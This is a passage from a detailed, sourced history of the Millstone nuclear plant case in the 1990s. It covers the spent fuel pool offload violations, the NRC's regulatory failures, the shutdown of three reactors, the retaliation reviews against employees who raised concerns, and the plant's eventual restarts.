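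The third consultant, a retired NRC official named Jim Partlow, spent four hours in December asking Galatis why he was pursuing the matter. The technical reports won Partlow over, and he began questioning Kacich instead. According to Time, he wrote Kacich two memos in March 1994 supporting Galatis, criticizing the company for taking so long and suggesting that it reward Galatis for working within the system. Northeast formed another task force.

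This account relies heavily on Galatis and Betancourt, particularly for what people said in private. Their central claim has better support. Three outside reviewers paid by the company all sided with Galatis, and the NRC later agreed that Northeast had been "slow to recognize" the problem. The NRC did not treat the delay as a violation, because the plant had not offloaded a core in the meantime and Northeast reported the problem promptly once it had its contractor's analysis.

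DeBarba told Time that Holtec and Galatis had used overly cautious calculations, that experience had shown no problem, and that operators would have plenty of time to correct any that arose. He said the NRC had accepted full-core offloads in 1977 if they were "necessary or desirable for operational considerations." He called the dispute "legitimate professional differences of opinion" among people who lived near the plant and had no reason to want it to be unsafe.

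Some of this is right. The pool had stayed within its temperature limit, there would have been time to respond to a failure, and the NRC encouraged full-core offloads as a way to reduce the risks of a shutdown. In 1999 the agency took no enforcement action over the routine full-core offloads. It cited the company only for violations connected with starting them early, and did not fine it. The argument from experience is weaker, because the pool had stayed cool in past refuelings with shutdown cooling working, and Galatis was asking what would happen if it wasn't. Permission to move a full core also doesn't justify ignoring the 250-hour wait.

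Managers also had financial reasons not to pursue the question. Time reported that Northeast's bonus system rewarded employees who did not raise costly safety issues and reduced the bonuses of those who hurt productivity. The company replied that it had separate bonuses for people who raised safety issues, but Galatis never received one. In early 1994, Northeast's internal program for safety concerns had only a director who had been in the job for about eight weeks, a secretary and some part-time volunteers, according to the NRC's *Millstone Nuclear Power Station Combined Inspection 245/94-01; 336/94-01; 423/94-01* (1994). The program relied on plant staff to resolve most technical concerns, so it could offer someone in Galatis's position little independent judgment.

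### The October 1993 event report

On September 17, 1993, 15 months after Galatis's memo, Northeast told the NRC that Millstone 1 might have operated outside its design basis. It followed up on October 18 with a written event report, which Lochbaum attached to his 2012 letter.

A contractor had calculated for Northeast, as a preliminary result, that the pool would exceed 150°F if the shutdown cooling system failed just as operators finished moving the full core and nobody took corrective action. The calculation assumed that operators began 150 hours after shutdown and moved ten assemblies an hour. The report acknowledged that Millstone 1 "typically performs a full core offload" and attributed the problem to inappropriate assumptions in the analysis supporting the 1988 application. Northeast promised to revise the safety analysis report to match its practice, and to introduce controls before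 the next refueling.

The NRC later found the event report incomplete because it presented the early transfer as a hypothetical scenario and omitted the dates of the actual transfers. Operators had started moving a full core before 150 hours at least seven times, so the real conditions had been worse than the hypothetical ones. The NRC could learn from the report that the plant usually offloaded the full core, but not how early the transfers had started or how often they had started early.

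Galatis's persistence may not have been the only reason Northeast reported the pool problem when it did. On the same day in September, the company reported another Millstone 1 design flaw, which it had found in February but had not considered reportable. NRC inspectors attributed that late report to stricter criteria the company had adopted after an outside audit. The same criteria may have made it harder to leave the pool problem unreported. But Northeast could report the problem only because it finally had a calculation, which Galatis had been pressing for since 1992.

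### What the NRC knew and did

Some NRC staff had known for years that Millstone 1 offloaded its full core. Far fewer knew that this conflicted with the safety analysis report, and nothing indicates that anyone at the agency knew before 1994 how early the transfers had started.

| Date | Inside Northeast | At the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| June 1988 | Operators had been starting offloads early since 1974 | Staff heard that the plant offloaded full cores, and received an analysis with a 250-hour wait |
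| June 1992 | Managers had Galatis's memo | No sign that anyone recognized the conflict |
| June 1993 | Holtec had agreed with Galatis, and DeBarba had his memo | The project manager for Millstone 1 knew that there was a problem |
| October 1993 | The president and the head of the nuclear group were receiving letters from Galatis | The regional administrator, the senior resident inspector and the project manager had the event report, without the dates of the early offloads |
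| April 1994 | Partlow had supported Galatis in writing | Inspectors had reviewed the event report and judged the violation minor |

NRC chairman Shirley Jackson wrote in November 1995 that regional staff had told the Inspector General they knew about the full-core offloads but did not know that the practice was inconsistent with the safety analysis report. Headquarters staff had opportunities to evaluate the practice but did not do so. The Inspector General found no evidence that NRC staff had conspired with the company to cover it up.

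The resident inspectors missed the conflict because they did not know the relevant sections of the safety analysis report. They had also seen full-core offloads at other plants and often assumed that Millstone had permission for them. Representative Sam Gejdenson, whose district included Millstone, summarized these findings in a January 1996 letter, quoting the Inspector General's conclusion that inspectors had received no guidance or briefings specific to the plant.

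James Andersen, the NRC's project manager for Millstone 1, handled the plant's licensing from headquarters. He told the Inspector General that he had always known about the full-core offloads but learned only in June 1993 that they were a problem. According to Time, he did not tell his superiors. He also talked with Kacich about Galatis's concerns and how the plant could get through its next refueling.

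The 1990 guidance required headquarters staff to take allegations to the coordinator promptly. But Andersen was hearing about the concern from the company's licensing director, and may have regarded it as an ordinary licensing matter. The system was weak here because an allegations board could consider a case only if someone on the staff recognized it as an allegation. The company accused of the violation was also explaining the problem to the official who oversaw its license.

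Lochbaum and another engineer, Don Prevatte, had also reported a different pool cooling problem to the NRC, at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. On October 7, 1993, eleven days before Northeast's written report, the NRC (1993) issued an information notice on the potential loss of spent fuel pool cooling. The notice went to the 35 US reactors that shared Susquehanna's design, including Millstone 1, according to Time, but did not require any action.

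Millstone 1 shut down for refueling on January 14, 1994. This time operators moved a third of the core first, then waited up to 14 days for the heat to fall before moving the rest. Northeast planned the wait so that the pool would stay below 150°F even if a cooling pump failed. By late February, inspectors had confirmed that all the fuel was in the pool. Galatis had thus already changed how the plant refueled, although its safety analysis report still described a full-core offload as an emergency measure.

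The inspectors also reviewed the event report, along with 15 others from the three reactors, in the same inspection. In their own report of April 22, 1994, they wrote that Millstone 1 had historically offloaded its full core and that this did not match the analysis. They noted that the company's scenario assumed no help from shutdown cooling or operator action, and found the corrective actions adequate. They classified the mismatch as a violation of minor safety significance and, under the NRC's enforcement policy, did not cite the company for it. A citation would have required a formal notice of violation.

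Given the facts in the event report, this decision was defensible. But the inspectors discussed a full-core transfer at 150 hours without mentioning that the approved wait was 250 hours, and they relied on the company's description of its past practice. The agency said in 1999 that it would have taken stronger action if it had known the full extent of the early offloads, which refueling logs could have shown in 1994.

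The inspectors also called the problem "licensee identified." The NRC treated violations more leniently when companies found them themselves, because it wanted companies to look for problems and fix them. An employee had found this violation, and the company had taken more than a year to report it. The policy did not account for this, so Northeast received credit for a discovery that its managers had resisted.

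Two weeks later, on May 6, 1994, the NRC's Office of Investigations opened a case on possible willful wrongdoing in the offloads, which inspectors had just treated as a minor matter. The case stayed open until March 29, 1996. Galatis also took his concern to the NRC himself and found that officials there had known about the full-core offloads for about a decade.

In early 1995, almost three years after Galatis looked for a heat calculation, the investigators had not finished and the NRC had not penalized anyone over the pool. Northeast did not ask for a license amendment to make full-core offloads a normal part of refueling until July 28. Galatis filed a public petition against the plant less than four weeks later.

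## Petition, press coverage and the shutdown of three reactors, 1995 to 1996

Northeast's July 1995 request for a license amendment followed talks with the NRC about Galatis's concerns. According to Time, James Andersen, the NRC's project manager for Millstone 1, visited the site on June 10 to discuss the concerns with Richard Kacich's licensing staff, but would not meet Galatis. Northeast could either apply for an amendment, which required NRC review and public comment, or update its safety reports itself, but only if the problem was not an unreviewed safety question. Andersen called an amendment "the cleaner way to go," though Northeast's managers doubted they could get one before the autumn refueling.

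By then Galatis distrusted the agency as well as his employer. An agent from the Office of Investigations had talked to Northeast about his allegations, a breach of confidentiality that the NRC called "inadvertent." In the company's files, Galatis had also found a draft NRC inspection report on the pool, which somebody at the agency had emailed to Kacich's department. He suspected that NRC officials were coaching the company. The June meeting was not improper in itself, because regulators have to talk to a company about how it will comply, but sending the company a draft inspection report is harder to justify.

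### The petition of August 21, 1995

Galatis filed a 2.206 petition on August 21 together with We the People, a Massachusetts clearinghouse for nuclear whistleblowers. They alleged that Northeast had "knowingly, willingly, and flagrantly" operated Millstone 1 in violation of its license, and had used false statements to obtain two earlier amendments, including the 1989 approval to store more fuel. According to the NRC's *Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (1999), the agency's final decision on the petition, they asked it to:

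- suspend the license until 60 days after the plant was back in compliance;
- revoke the license until the plant fully complied with its terms;
- analyze independently the radiation doses outside the plant if the pool lost all its water;
- penalize Northeast under the rules on deliberate misconduct and inaccurate information;
- deny the amendment Northeast had requested in July.

A week later they added that Millstone 2, Millstone 3 and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire also offloaded full cores in violation of their licenses. NRC staff later concluded that Millstone 3 and Seabrook could do this safely, and that Millstone 2 did not do it routinely.

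Newspapers covered the petition within days. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant*, a federal official suggested that no utility employee had ever asked the government to help close a plant he helped oversee. Galatis estimated that Northeast would have to spend $5 million to $15 million to bring the pool up to standard, and that full-core offloads saved the company about $18 million. He complained that the NRC "did not come out and look." Stephen Comley of We the People blamed the NRC more than Millstone, and accused the agency of acting like a consultant to the industry.

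### The October reply and the November amendment

On September 29 the NRC received a separate request for a hearing on the amendment, and on October 16 it set up a licensing board to consider the request. Galatis was looking for evidence of what operators had done in past refuelings, and on October 6 he read their logs on microfiche in Northeast's document room. According to Time, the logs showed that operators had started moving fuel as soon as 65 hours after shutdown, and that alarms had sounded.

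Opposition to Galatis was growing inside the company. Don Miller, a senior vice president, warned employees in a memo that antinuclear activists intended to close the station and eliminate 2,500 jobs. One colleague told Galatis that he was taking food out of his daughter's mouth. Eric DeBarba, the vice president of nuclear engineering, set up a task force to get the pool ready for the refueling but left out Galatis and his ally George Betancourt. The task force found six serious problems, most of which Galatis had already raised.

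William Russell, the director of the NRC's reactor office, replied to the petition on October 26. He said that the request to deny the amendment was outside the scope of 10 CFR 2.206 because it concerned a licensing action, and that his office would respond to the other requests. Those requests remained open, some until 1999, but Time presented the letter as a rejection of the petition, and Galatis's lawyer, Ernest Hadley, said the NRC had "denied his motion."

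The NRC had a legal reason for separating the request about the amendment from the request for penalties, since anyone who wants to contest an amendment can ask for a hearing, and someone had done so in September. But the amendment request, which the NRC set aside, was the urgent one. If the NRC approved the amendment, operators could move the full core that November, while a decision on penalties for past refuelings could wait.

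Northeast shut down Millstone 1 on November 4 for a planned 50-day refueling. Four days later NRC staff held a public meeting in Waterford, where the plant stands. They had arranged it at short notice because of growing public interest, according to an NRC letter to a local resident who had written to President Clinton in October. The staff explained why they thought a full-core offload was safe. They would not discuss the company's past conduct because the Inspector General and the Office of Investigations were investigating it.

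The next day the NRC issued the amendment, which made full-core offloads a normal part of refueling, subject to new safeguards. The NRC (1995) announced that operators had to wait at least 100 hours after shutdown and keep the pool at or below 140°F. Both loops of the shutdown cooling system had to be working. NRC staff had independently checked the company's calculations. Operators began moving fuel the following morning and finished on November 19, while NRC inspectors watched closely.

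The amendment let Northeast move a full core much sooner than the 250 hours assumed in the old safety analysis report. The shorter wait was acceptable because the plant now had the second cooling connection, the procedure and the calculation it had lacked. Galatis failed to stop the amendment, but he had been asking for such a calculation since 1992.

### The Inspector General's findings and the December demand

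Leo Norton, the acting Inspector General, took the unusual step of presenting his preliminary findings at a public meeting in New London on December 5. He issued the final report on December 21. James Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations and its most senior staff official, reported that date to the commissioners in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996).

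Inspectors and headquarters staff knew about the full-core offloads but did not recognize them as a violation, which Norton blamed on poor training. He had found no evidence of a conspiracy with Northeast, but was still investigating whether NRC staff had colluded with the company after Galatis came forward. "The agency completely failed," he told Time. He was most troubled that officials as senior as Russell had known about the offloads and seen nothing wrong with them.

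The staff may have had a better case than Norton allowed, since the NRC later did not penalize anyone for routine full-core offloads and cited Northeast only over the early ones. In its 1999 decision, the NRC reasoned that neither the company nor the staff had understood the words "abnormal" and "emergency" in the safety analysis report as a promise to offload the full core rarely. On this reading, the staff failed by never comparing the plant's practice with its analysis. However, the 1999 decision came from Russell's old office, so it was not a neutral judgment of the staff's conduct.

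Before his public meeting, Norton had briefed Shirley Jackson, who had become the NRC's chairman in July. On November 30 Jackson wrote to Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut that, in response to the findings, she had ordered a review of why the agency had not acted sooner on the refueling practices and had asked staff to reconsider the rules that let companies change their plants without NRC approval. She conceded in Time that "the ball got dropped," but refused to meet Galatis or take his call because he was part of a pending proceeding.

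Millstone 1 was shut down for a planned refueling that would have ended around December 24. On December 13 the NRC sent Northeast a letter under 10 CFR 50.54(f), which lets the agency require a licensee to provide information under oath so that it can decide whether to suspend, modify or revoke a license. Northeast now had to describe, before restarting the reactor, what it had done to make sure the plant would operate in accordance with its license, the NRC's regulations and its own safety analysis report.

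Northeast could not restart the reactor until it had answered the letter, although the letter did not formally order the company to keep it shut. To answer truthfully, the company had to compare the whole plant with its paperwork. Time described this as the comprehensive examination Galatis had asked for two years earlier.

### Millstone 2 and Millstone 3

The NRC's senior managers met twice a year to discuss which plants were performing poorly. In January 1996 they put all three Millstone reactors on the agency's watch list in Category 2, for plants that could keep operating but had weaknesses requiring closer attention. The NRC (1996) announced the decision on January 31. The managers also decided to send a team to Millstone to inspect how the company dealt with equipment that did not meet requirements. Taylor's paper to the commissioners had already mentioned this inspection on January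 23, nearly six weeks before the Time story.

Northeast shut down Millstone 2 on February 20 because of a possible fault in its high-pressure safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor if a pipe breaks. Later in such an accident, the pumps draw water that has collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment building. Northeast concluded that debris in this water could plug the valves controlling the flow, so it declared both trains of the system inoperable. It also found that the mesh over the sump let through larger debris than the design allowed.

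Two days later a team at Northeast completed an internal report known as ACR 7007. According to an NRC information notice of March 1996, the company had set up the team in response to the December letter to find out why the safety analysis report for Millstone 1 contained so many errors. The team found that the safety analysis report had been wrong since the company compiled its updated version in 1986 and 1987. Northeast "did not see" it "as a document that was required to be accurate," as the NRC summarized the findings. From 1985 to 1996 people at the company had repeatedly warned management about these weaknesses. Managers had promised the NRC to correct them but kept those promises only in part or not at all. The team warned that Millstone 2, Millstone 3 and Haddam Neck, another Connecticut reactor run by the company, might have the same problems.

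Time published its cover story, dated March 4, while Millstone 1 and Millstone 2 were shut down and Millstone 3 was running at full power. On March 7 the NRC sent Northeast two more letters demanding information under oath, citing the ACR 7007 report and its own inspections. Northeast had to satisfy the agency about Millstone 2 before restarting it. It had 30 days to respond about Millstone 3 and Haddam Neck, which could keep running in the meantime. The NRC acknowledged that its inspectors had not found similar design problems at Millstone 3.

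The special inspection team worked at Millstone 2 and Millstone 3 from March 11 to 29, and returned in May. At Millstone 3, it found that workers had left plastic shipping plugs in Rosemount transmitters, although the manufacturer's instructions required steel plugs. Paul Blanch had reported a different defect in the same brand of transmitter in the 1980s. The team also found that a company procedure disabled an emergency pump during startup and shutdown, when the license required the pump to be available.

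On March 30 Northeast shut down Millstone 3 after discovering that valves on piping for an auxiliary feedwater pump did not meet NRC requirements for sealing the containment building. The pump supplies cooling water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. After the shutdown, Northeast found that engineers had not properly accounted for high temperatures when they calculated the stress on pipes in another emergency cooling system. Both faults had existed since the reactor began operating more than ten years earlier. In a new letter on April 4, the NRC told the company that it would have to resolve these problems and provide assurances about Millstone 3 before restarting it.

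| Reactor | Date of shutdown | Stated reason | Demand for information under oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone 1 | November 4, 1995 | Planned refueling | December 13, 1995 |
| Millstone 2 | February 20, 1996 | Debris could plug safety injection valves | March 7, 1996 |
| Millstone 3 | March 30, 1996 | Containment isolation valves did not meet NRC requirements | March 7 and April 4, 1996 |

### The confirmatory order of August 14, 1996

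On May 21 the NRC told Northeast to list the design problems it had found at each reactor and explain how it planned to fix them. In June the company, which intended to restart Millstone 3 first, listed 881 problems it had identified since the ACR 7007 report and proposed to correct 378 before restarting. By July 2 it had listed 1,187 and proposed to correct 597 before restarting. Many of these may have been errors in documents, but the company chose items for early correction because they could affect whether equipment worked, raise an unreviewed safety question, or reveal a mismatch between the plant and its safety analysis report.

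The NRC's staff still had Millstone in Category 2 when they briefed the commissioners on June 25. Three days later, the commissioners directed the staff to move all three reactors to Category 3 (NRC, 1996). Plants in this category had to stay shut down until the company showed it had programs in place to improve them substantially. No other plants were in it. From then on, Northeast needed the commissioners' permission to restart the reactors.

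The NRC issued the confirmatory order on August 14. Northeast had agreed to its terms a day earlier and waived its right to a hearing. The order required Northeast to hire an independent team, approved by the NRC, to check whether the company's own program had found and fixed the design problems. The team would examine selected systems at each reactor, including all changes made to them since the NRC first licensed the plant. It would report to the NRC and the company at the same time, so that managers could not edit its findings first. The team had to finish its work on a reactor, to the NRC's satisfaction, before that reactor could restart.

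Russell justified the order with more than two dozen examples of design problems. Only two concerned the fuel pool at Millstone 1, and one was the early offloads. A modification at the same reactor had left the emergency power system vulnerable to a single failure that would have stopped both power sources from starting properly. At Millstone 2, someone had extended a drain line to the outside of a building without documenting the change. The line froze and disabled both trains of the service water system, which carries heat away from plant equipment. Russell also wrote that Northeast had known of serious weaknesses in its internal oversight since 1991. In his cover letter, he acknowledged signs of weakness in the NRC's own oversight of the plant.

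### What caused the shutdowns

Northeast shut down Millstone 1 to refuel it, according to the NRC's own chronology. In one popular but mistaken version, the NRC closed the plant. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Millstone Nuclear Power Plant, Connecticut*, for example, says the agency ordered Millstone 1 to shut down in 1995 over safety concerns. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, confirmed that the company had shut the plant down. By then the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. Companies usually shut plants down themselves when they find a violation, often after heavy NRC involvement, and the agency can then stop them from restarting.

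None of the stated reasons for the shutdowns was the heat in the fuel pool, so the popular account that Galatis's complaint closed all three reactors is also wrong about how they stopped. Time made the narrower claim that Millstone 1 was "still shut down" because of Galatis, which the record supports much better. Northeast would probably have restarted that reactor around the end of December if the NRC had not sent its letter, and the letter resulted from investigations into the practice he had reported.

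The NRC later described Galatis's influence cautiously, writing in its 1999 decision that the staff's follow-up of the petitioners' concerns had "led, in part," to the discovery of the wider design problems. Hugh Thompson, the acting executive director, was more direct in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997). He named the mismatch between refueling practice and the information given to the NRC as the issue that had started the agency's reviews, investigations and inspections. He did not mention Galatis, who had found the mismatch.

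Hadley was angrier about the order of events, complaining that the NRC had ignored his client and then "validated his concerns after the fact." This fairly describes the amendment, which the agency granted before Norton had reported and before it had demanded a review of the plant. It is less fair to the investigators, who had opened a case in May 1994 but had produced little by late 1995.

Critics in Connecticut were more concerned with how the plant had deteriorated. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997), a 14-member body that the state legislature created in 1996, blamed cost cutting by Northeast's senior management and an "inappropriate and arrogant management style." It held the NRC partly responsible for letting the problems continue for years. The council relied on an NRC review of employee concerns, public comments and whistleblowers' allegations, and did not conduct an engineering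 investigation. One member was a Northeast vice president.

These accounts are compatible. Poor management explains why the plant no longer matched its documents, and Galatis's persistence helps explain why the NRC started checking in 1995. The number of faults explains why the reactors stayed shut for so long. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

| Proposed link | Evidence |
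|---|---|
| The petition led the Inspector General to investigate the refuelings | Documented: Taylor (1996) places the investigation after the petition and says it covered matters raised there, along with other allegations |
| The investigations led to the December 13 letter | Mostly documented: the August order describes the potential violations found that autumn, then the letter |
| The letter led Northeast to produce the ACR 7007 report | Documented in the NRC's March 1996 information notice |
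| The ACR 7007 report led to the March 7 demands about Millstone 2 and Millstone 3 | Documented in the letters themselves |
| The petition led the NRC to put Millstone on the watch list | Inferred from timing |
| Closer scrutiny led Northeast to find the valve faults that stopped Millstone 2 and Millstone 3 | Inferred from timing |
| The Time story made the NRC stricter | Inferred from timing |

Documents link the petition to the demands for information that kept the reactors shut, but none links it to the valve faults that stopped Millstone 2 and Millstone 3. By February, Northeast's engineers knew that the NRC was about to inspect their work and that colleagues were finding errors at Millstone 1, so they may have looked harder for faults and been readier to declare equipment inoperable. But they might have found the valve faults anyway. Northeast would then have had to fix them, but it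 could probably have restarted each reactor afterward if there had been no wider questions about its designs.

It is similarly hard to say what led the NRC to put Millstone on its watch list. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International considered the listing no surprise because the plant's performance had been getting worse since the early 1990s. The NRC therefore had enough reason to act without Galatis. But GAO found that it listed Millstone only years after recognizing that the plant had many safety problems. The petition and Norton's investigation probably affected when the NRC listed Millstone more than whether it did.

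The change of chairman complicates this further. Jackson took over a month before Galatis filed his petition. The Christian Science Monitor's *By-the-Book NRC Chief Starts to Shake Up Old-Boy Agency* reported in June 1996 that she was pressing both staff and utilities to follow the rules. A less demanding chairman might have treated the offloads as an isolated violation. Jackson might also have found it harder to justify such a broad review without Norton's findings about the NRC's staff. Her November letter shows that those findings prompted at least the agency's review of its own procedures.

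The NRC's routine inspections did little to uncover the problem. Jackson told GAO that the agency had stopped inspecting plants' design bases too early and should have put more resources into finding the problems at Millstone. The special inspection in March was much more useful, particularly at Millstone 3. Until then, the NRC had suspected problems there mainly because of the company's internal report, and had let the reactor keep running. The inspection gave the NRC its own evidence. The company found the valve fault that stopped the reactor, but the inspectors' findings made a quick restart less likely.

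The Time story came too late to have caused much of this. By its cover date of March 4, the NRC had demanded the review of Millstone 1, put the station on the watch list and planned the special inspection. Northeast had by then shut down Millstone 2 and completed the ACR 7007 report. The March 7 letters came after the cover date, but they relied on that report, which was only two weeks old. Time's reporters had interviewed Jackson and Norton before publication, so some officials knew that a national story was coming. This may have influenced them before the story appeared, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

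Local pressure had started well before the Time article. By October 1995 Senator Christopher Dodd, Representative Sam Gejdenson and town officials were asking about the plant's safety, and the NRC held its November meeting because residents were worried. The article gave the case a national audience, and at least one reader wrote to the NRC about it within two weeks. If the article influenced any NRC decision, it was most likely the move to Category 3 in June, when the commissioners overruled their staff. But by then the commissioners knew about hundreds of design problems at Millstone, and the NRC did not mention the article when it announced the decision.

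## What the investigations concluded and how the plant restarted, 1996 to 1999

While Northeast's engineers were listing design problems, an NRC team was reviewing how the company and the agency had treated employees who reported such problems. James Taylor, the NRC's executive director, had ordered the review on December 12, 1995, the day before the letter that kept Millstone 1 shut. The NRC called the team the Millstone Independent Review Group, and Connecticut's advisory council called the team's findings the Hannon report. The group was not fully independent, because Taylor gave the job to the NRC's reactor office, whose staff had overlooked the offloads.

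### The review of employee concerns

The group examined selected concerns that Millstone employees had raised between 1985 and December 1, 1995, looking for root causes and for patterns across cases. *Followup to the Annual Report on Allegations and Responses to Recommendations* (Thompson, 1997) says that the group studied the records and interviewed more than 40 people, including NRC staff, Northeast managers, and current and former employees. In August 1996 the group discussed its preliminary findings privately with allegers before presenting them to the company and the public.

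The NRC (1996) announced the group's findings on October 24. The group found that Millstone had not tolerated dissent for at least several years, and that this had led to repeated retaliation. Employees had brought the NRC an average of 42 allegations a year, which the group took as a sign that Northeast's own program was not resolving their concerns. For comparison, Thompson gave an average of 10 allegations per reactor site for fiscal year 1996, though Millstone had three reactors and many sites had fewer.

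The group wrote, "None of the findings of this team are new." A Northeast task group had described the lack of trust between employees and managers in August 1991. Outside consultants found similar problems in May 1995. Another company team did too in January 1996, reporting that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns and generally could not admit their own errors.

The group also found that the vast majority of the concerns had little safety significance. Many involved potentially important faults in procedures or quality assurance, and a few proved significant for safety. Staff who receive dozens of mostly minor allegations a year from one site may stop looking for the few that matter. The group found signs of this at the NRC, including a view of allegations as "a necessary burden" that took time from more important work. It also found that the NRC underreacted to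 claims of retaliation and lacked effective ways to assess whether plant workers were afraid to speak up.

Thompson accepted much of this, but pointed out that the cases predated the reforms recommended in 1994. He disputed the group's criticism that the NRC seemed soft on retaliation, which he thought rested on a single case. In that case, NRC staff believed company officers had taken part in the retaliation or known about it, but did not think they had enough evidence to remove them. So the staff stated their opinion in a cover letter and did not charge the officers. The staff considered this aggressive, but the victim did not. The description resembles Paul Blanch's case, though Thompson did not name him.

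The group also objected that company lawyers sat in when NRC investigators interviewed employees. The company could then learn what witnesses had said, while the alleger's lawyer could not. Thompson replied that the interviews were voluntary and that employees could choose the company's lawyer to represent them, often at no cost. If the NRC refused to let that lawyer attend, it might lose the interview. This may be legally correct, but an employee has good reason to be careful when describing a manager's conduct in front of the company's lawyer.

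### The oversight order

On the same day as the review, the NRC issued its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), which barred Northeast from restarting any of the reactors until it had a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation. Northeast also had to hire an outside organization, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan. That organization's team could not include anyone who had been directly involved in the Millstone activities it would oversee.

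The overseers had free access to the site. They were to audit Northeast's investigations of retaliation, review its technical answers to concerns and survey employees. They had to report to the NRC and Northeast at the same time, at least every three months, and Northeast had to respond to each recommendation. If an employee brought them a safety allegation, they first had to encourage the person to tell Northeast or, failing that, the NRC. If the person refused both, the overseers accepted the allegation and forwarded it to the NRC. They could not withhold the person's name from the agency.

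Northeast Utilities chose Little Harbor Consultants, which had begun its oversight by about May 1997. The firm's contract barred it from other work for Northeast until 12 months after the order ended, so that it would have no reason to flatter the company to win future business.

Northeast tracked the backlog in its concerns program, how long investigations took, the number of retaliation cases, and the number of allegations that reached the NRC. Few complaints can also mean that employees are afraid to complain, but William Travers (1999), by then the NRC's executive director, also relied on surveys and interviews in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*. The overwhelming majority of employees said they were willing to raise concerns, and a strong majority of those who had used the company's program said they would use it again. The 1996 review group had warned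 that employees do not give meaningful answers to direct questions of this kind, but the surveys were more convincing because Little Harbor and NRC teams at the site reached similar conclusions.

### The fine and the restarts

On December 10, 1997, the NRC proposed fining Northeast $2.1 million, the largest penalty it had ever proposed. The NRC based the fine on inspections of all three reactors between October 1995 and the end of 1996. Northeast had not kept the plant as designed or promptly corrected discrepancies. The agency's executive director blamed a "deficient safety culture" that managers had fostered.

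The NRC had created a Special Projects Office in November 1996 to manage its work on Millstone (NRC, 1998). It had to judge the change in the plant's culture as well as the technical repairs. In 1997 the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (NEAC), the state's advisory body, called the change in culture the most difficult condition for a restart, because judging it was subjective. Some employees still did not feel comfortable reporting safety concerns to managers. The council also questioned the quality of Northeast's work on systems that the independent design team had not checked.

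The commissioners authorized the restart of Millstone 3 on June 15, 1998, and Northeast restarted it in July, about 27 months after the shutdown. Millstone 2 followed in 1999, after roughly three years shut down. Northeast never restarted Millstone 1, a decision Christianity Today attributed to economics. The magazine put the cost of the repairs at $1 billion or more, citing a later report in Time. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities.

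### The end of outside oversight

In January 1999 Travers recommended lifting the oversight order. The company's program had worked well for seven months with little involvement from Little Harbor, and relatively few allegations were reaching the NRC. Little Harbor's president also supported lifting the order. But Travers acknowledged "some fragility" in the programs and thought further outside audits would be useful.

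The commissioners lifted the order on March 9 by four votes to one. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), Shirley Jackson partly dissented. She accepted that Millstone had improved but objected that the staff were relying on future audits Northeast had offered voluntarily. She wanted the audits to be binding until the company had finished reorganizing and the NRC had decided whether Millstone 2 could restart. The other commissioners thought the company had met the order's conditions and asked the staff to keep monitoring the site.

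Jackson was right to object. Northeast planned to keep Little Harbor as a part-time auditor, which meant dropping the 12-month ban on further work. NRC staff did not object, because Little Harbor had been suitably critical and local people trusted it. But Little Harbor would now be auditing a client that could decline to renew its contract, the conflict the ban was meant to prevent.

On the day of the vote, the NRC (1999) proposed an $88,000 fine against Northeast for retaliating against two contract workers who had lost their jobs in 1997, while the order was in force. This was probably the case Travers had mentioned in January, which arose in the plant's motor-operated valve program in the summer of 1997. He had told the commissioners that they would probably consider the order before the staff issued the penalty. Travers considered the company's response to the case thorough. Outside oversight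 had not prevented retaliation, but Northeast was now more willing to investigate and correct it.

### What became of the retaliation claims

The NRC also had to reconsider several older retaliation cases. On December 31, 1998, its Inspector General questioned how the staff had handled dismissals at Northeast. Jackson first asked the staff for corrective actions, according to the NRC's *Chairman Jackson Directs Staff Review, Appropriate Corrective Actions* (1999). Later in January she appointed a new team, led by administrative judge G. Paul Bollwerk, to review three cases involving six workers. Nobody on the team had worked on the Millstone cases before.

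Under the team's test, set out in the NRC's *Report of Review* (1999), the worker must have raised a safety concern, the employer must have known about it, and the employer must have penalized the worker because of it. The last element is the hardest to prove, because managers rarely admit to retaliation and investigators usually have to infer the motive from circumstances. The team asked whether the evidence gave a reasonable expectation of proving that a violation had more likely than not occurred. As in Labor Department cases, the safety concern only had to be a contributing factor, which the team took to mean that it had meaningfully influenced the employer's decision. Northeast's poor record could support an inference of retaliation, but could not replace evidence about the particular worker.

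One case concerned two supervisors whom Northeast demoted in a November 1993 reorganization. The NRC (1999) released a case study of it with the workers' names blacked out. According to the case study, one of the supervisors had supported a colleague who believed that Northeast was violating the Millstone 1 license by the way it handled spent fuel. A few weeks before the reorganization, this supervisor warned Eric DeBarba, the vice president of nuclear engineering, that the colleague might go to the NRC. The colleague was almost certainly George Galatis.

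The same supervisor had also concluded that a valve in the reactor's containment would leak after 22 years without maintenance. Other managers insisted that the containment was still operable. About three years later, after a test by an outside firm, plant staff voted 17 to 1 that it was not.

DeBarba chaired the motel meeting where managers chose the new supervisors. They considered only people someone in the room proposed, and had no performance reviews in front of them. DeBarba said they were looking for the "best fit" and that they did not discuss who had raised safety concerns. But both demoted supervisors had strong reviews, and the managers could not convincingly explain why neither deserved consideration. Northeast had also destroyed some of the selection documents. The team concluded that the two supervisors' safety concerns had contributed to their demotions.

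The team also substantiated the complaint of an electrical engineering supervisor whom Northeast dismissed in August 1995. He had reported his boss for threatening to fire him and a subordinate if work on a safety system prolonged a refueling. Managers said he had performed poorly, but their main example was an incident that happened while he was on vacation. A company grievance committee later ordered his reinstatement.

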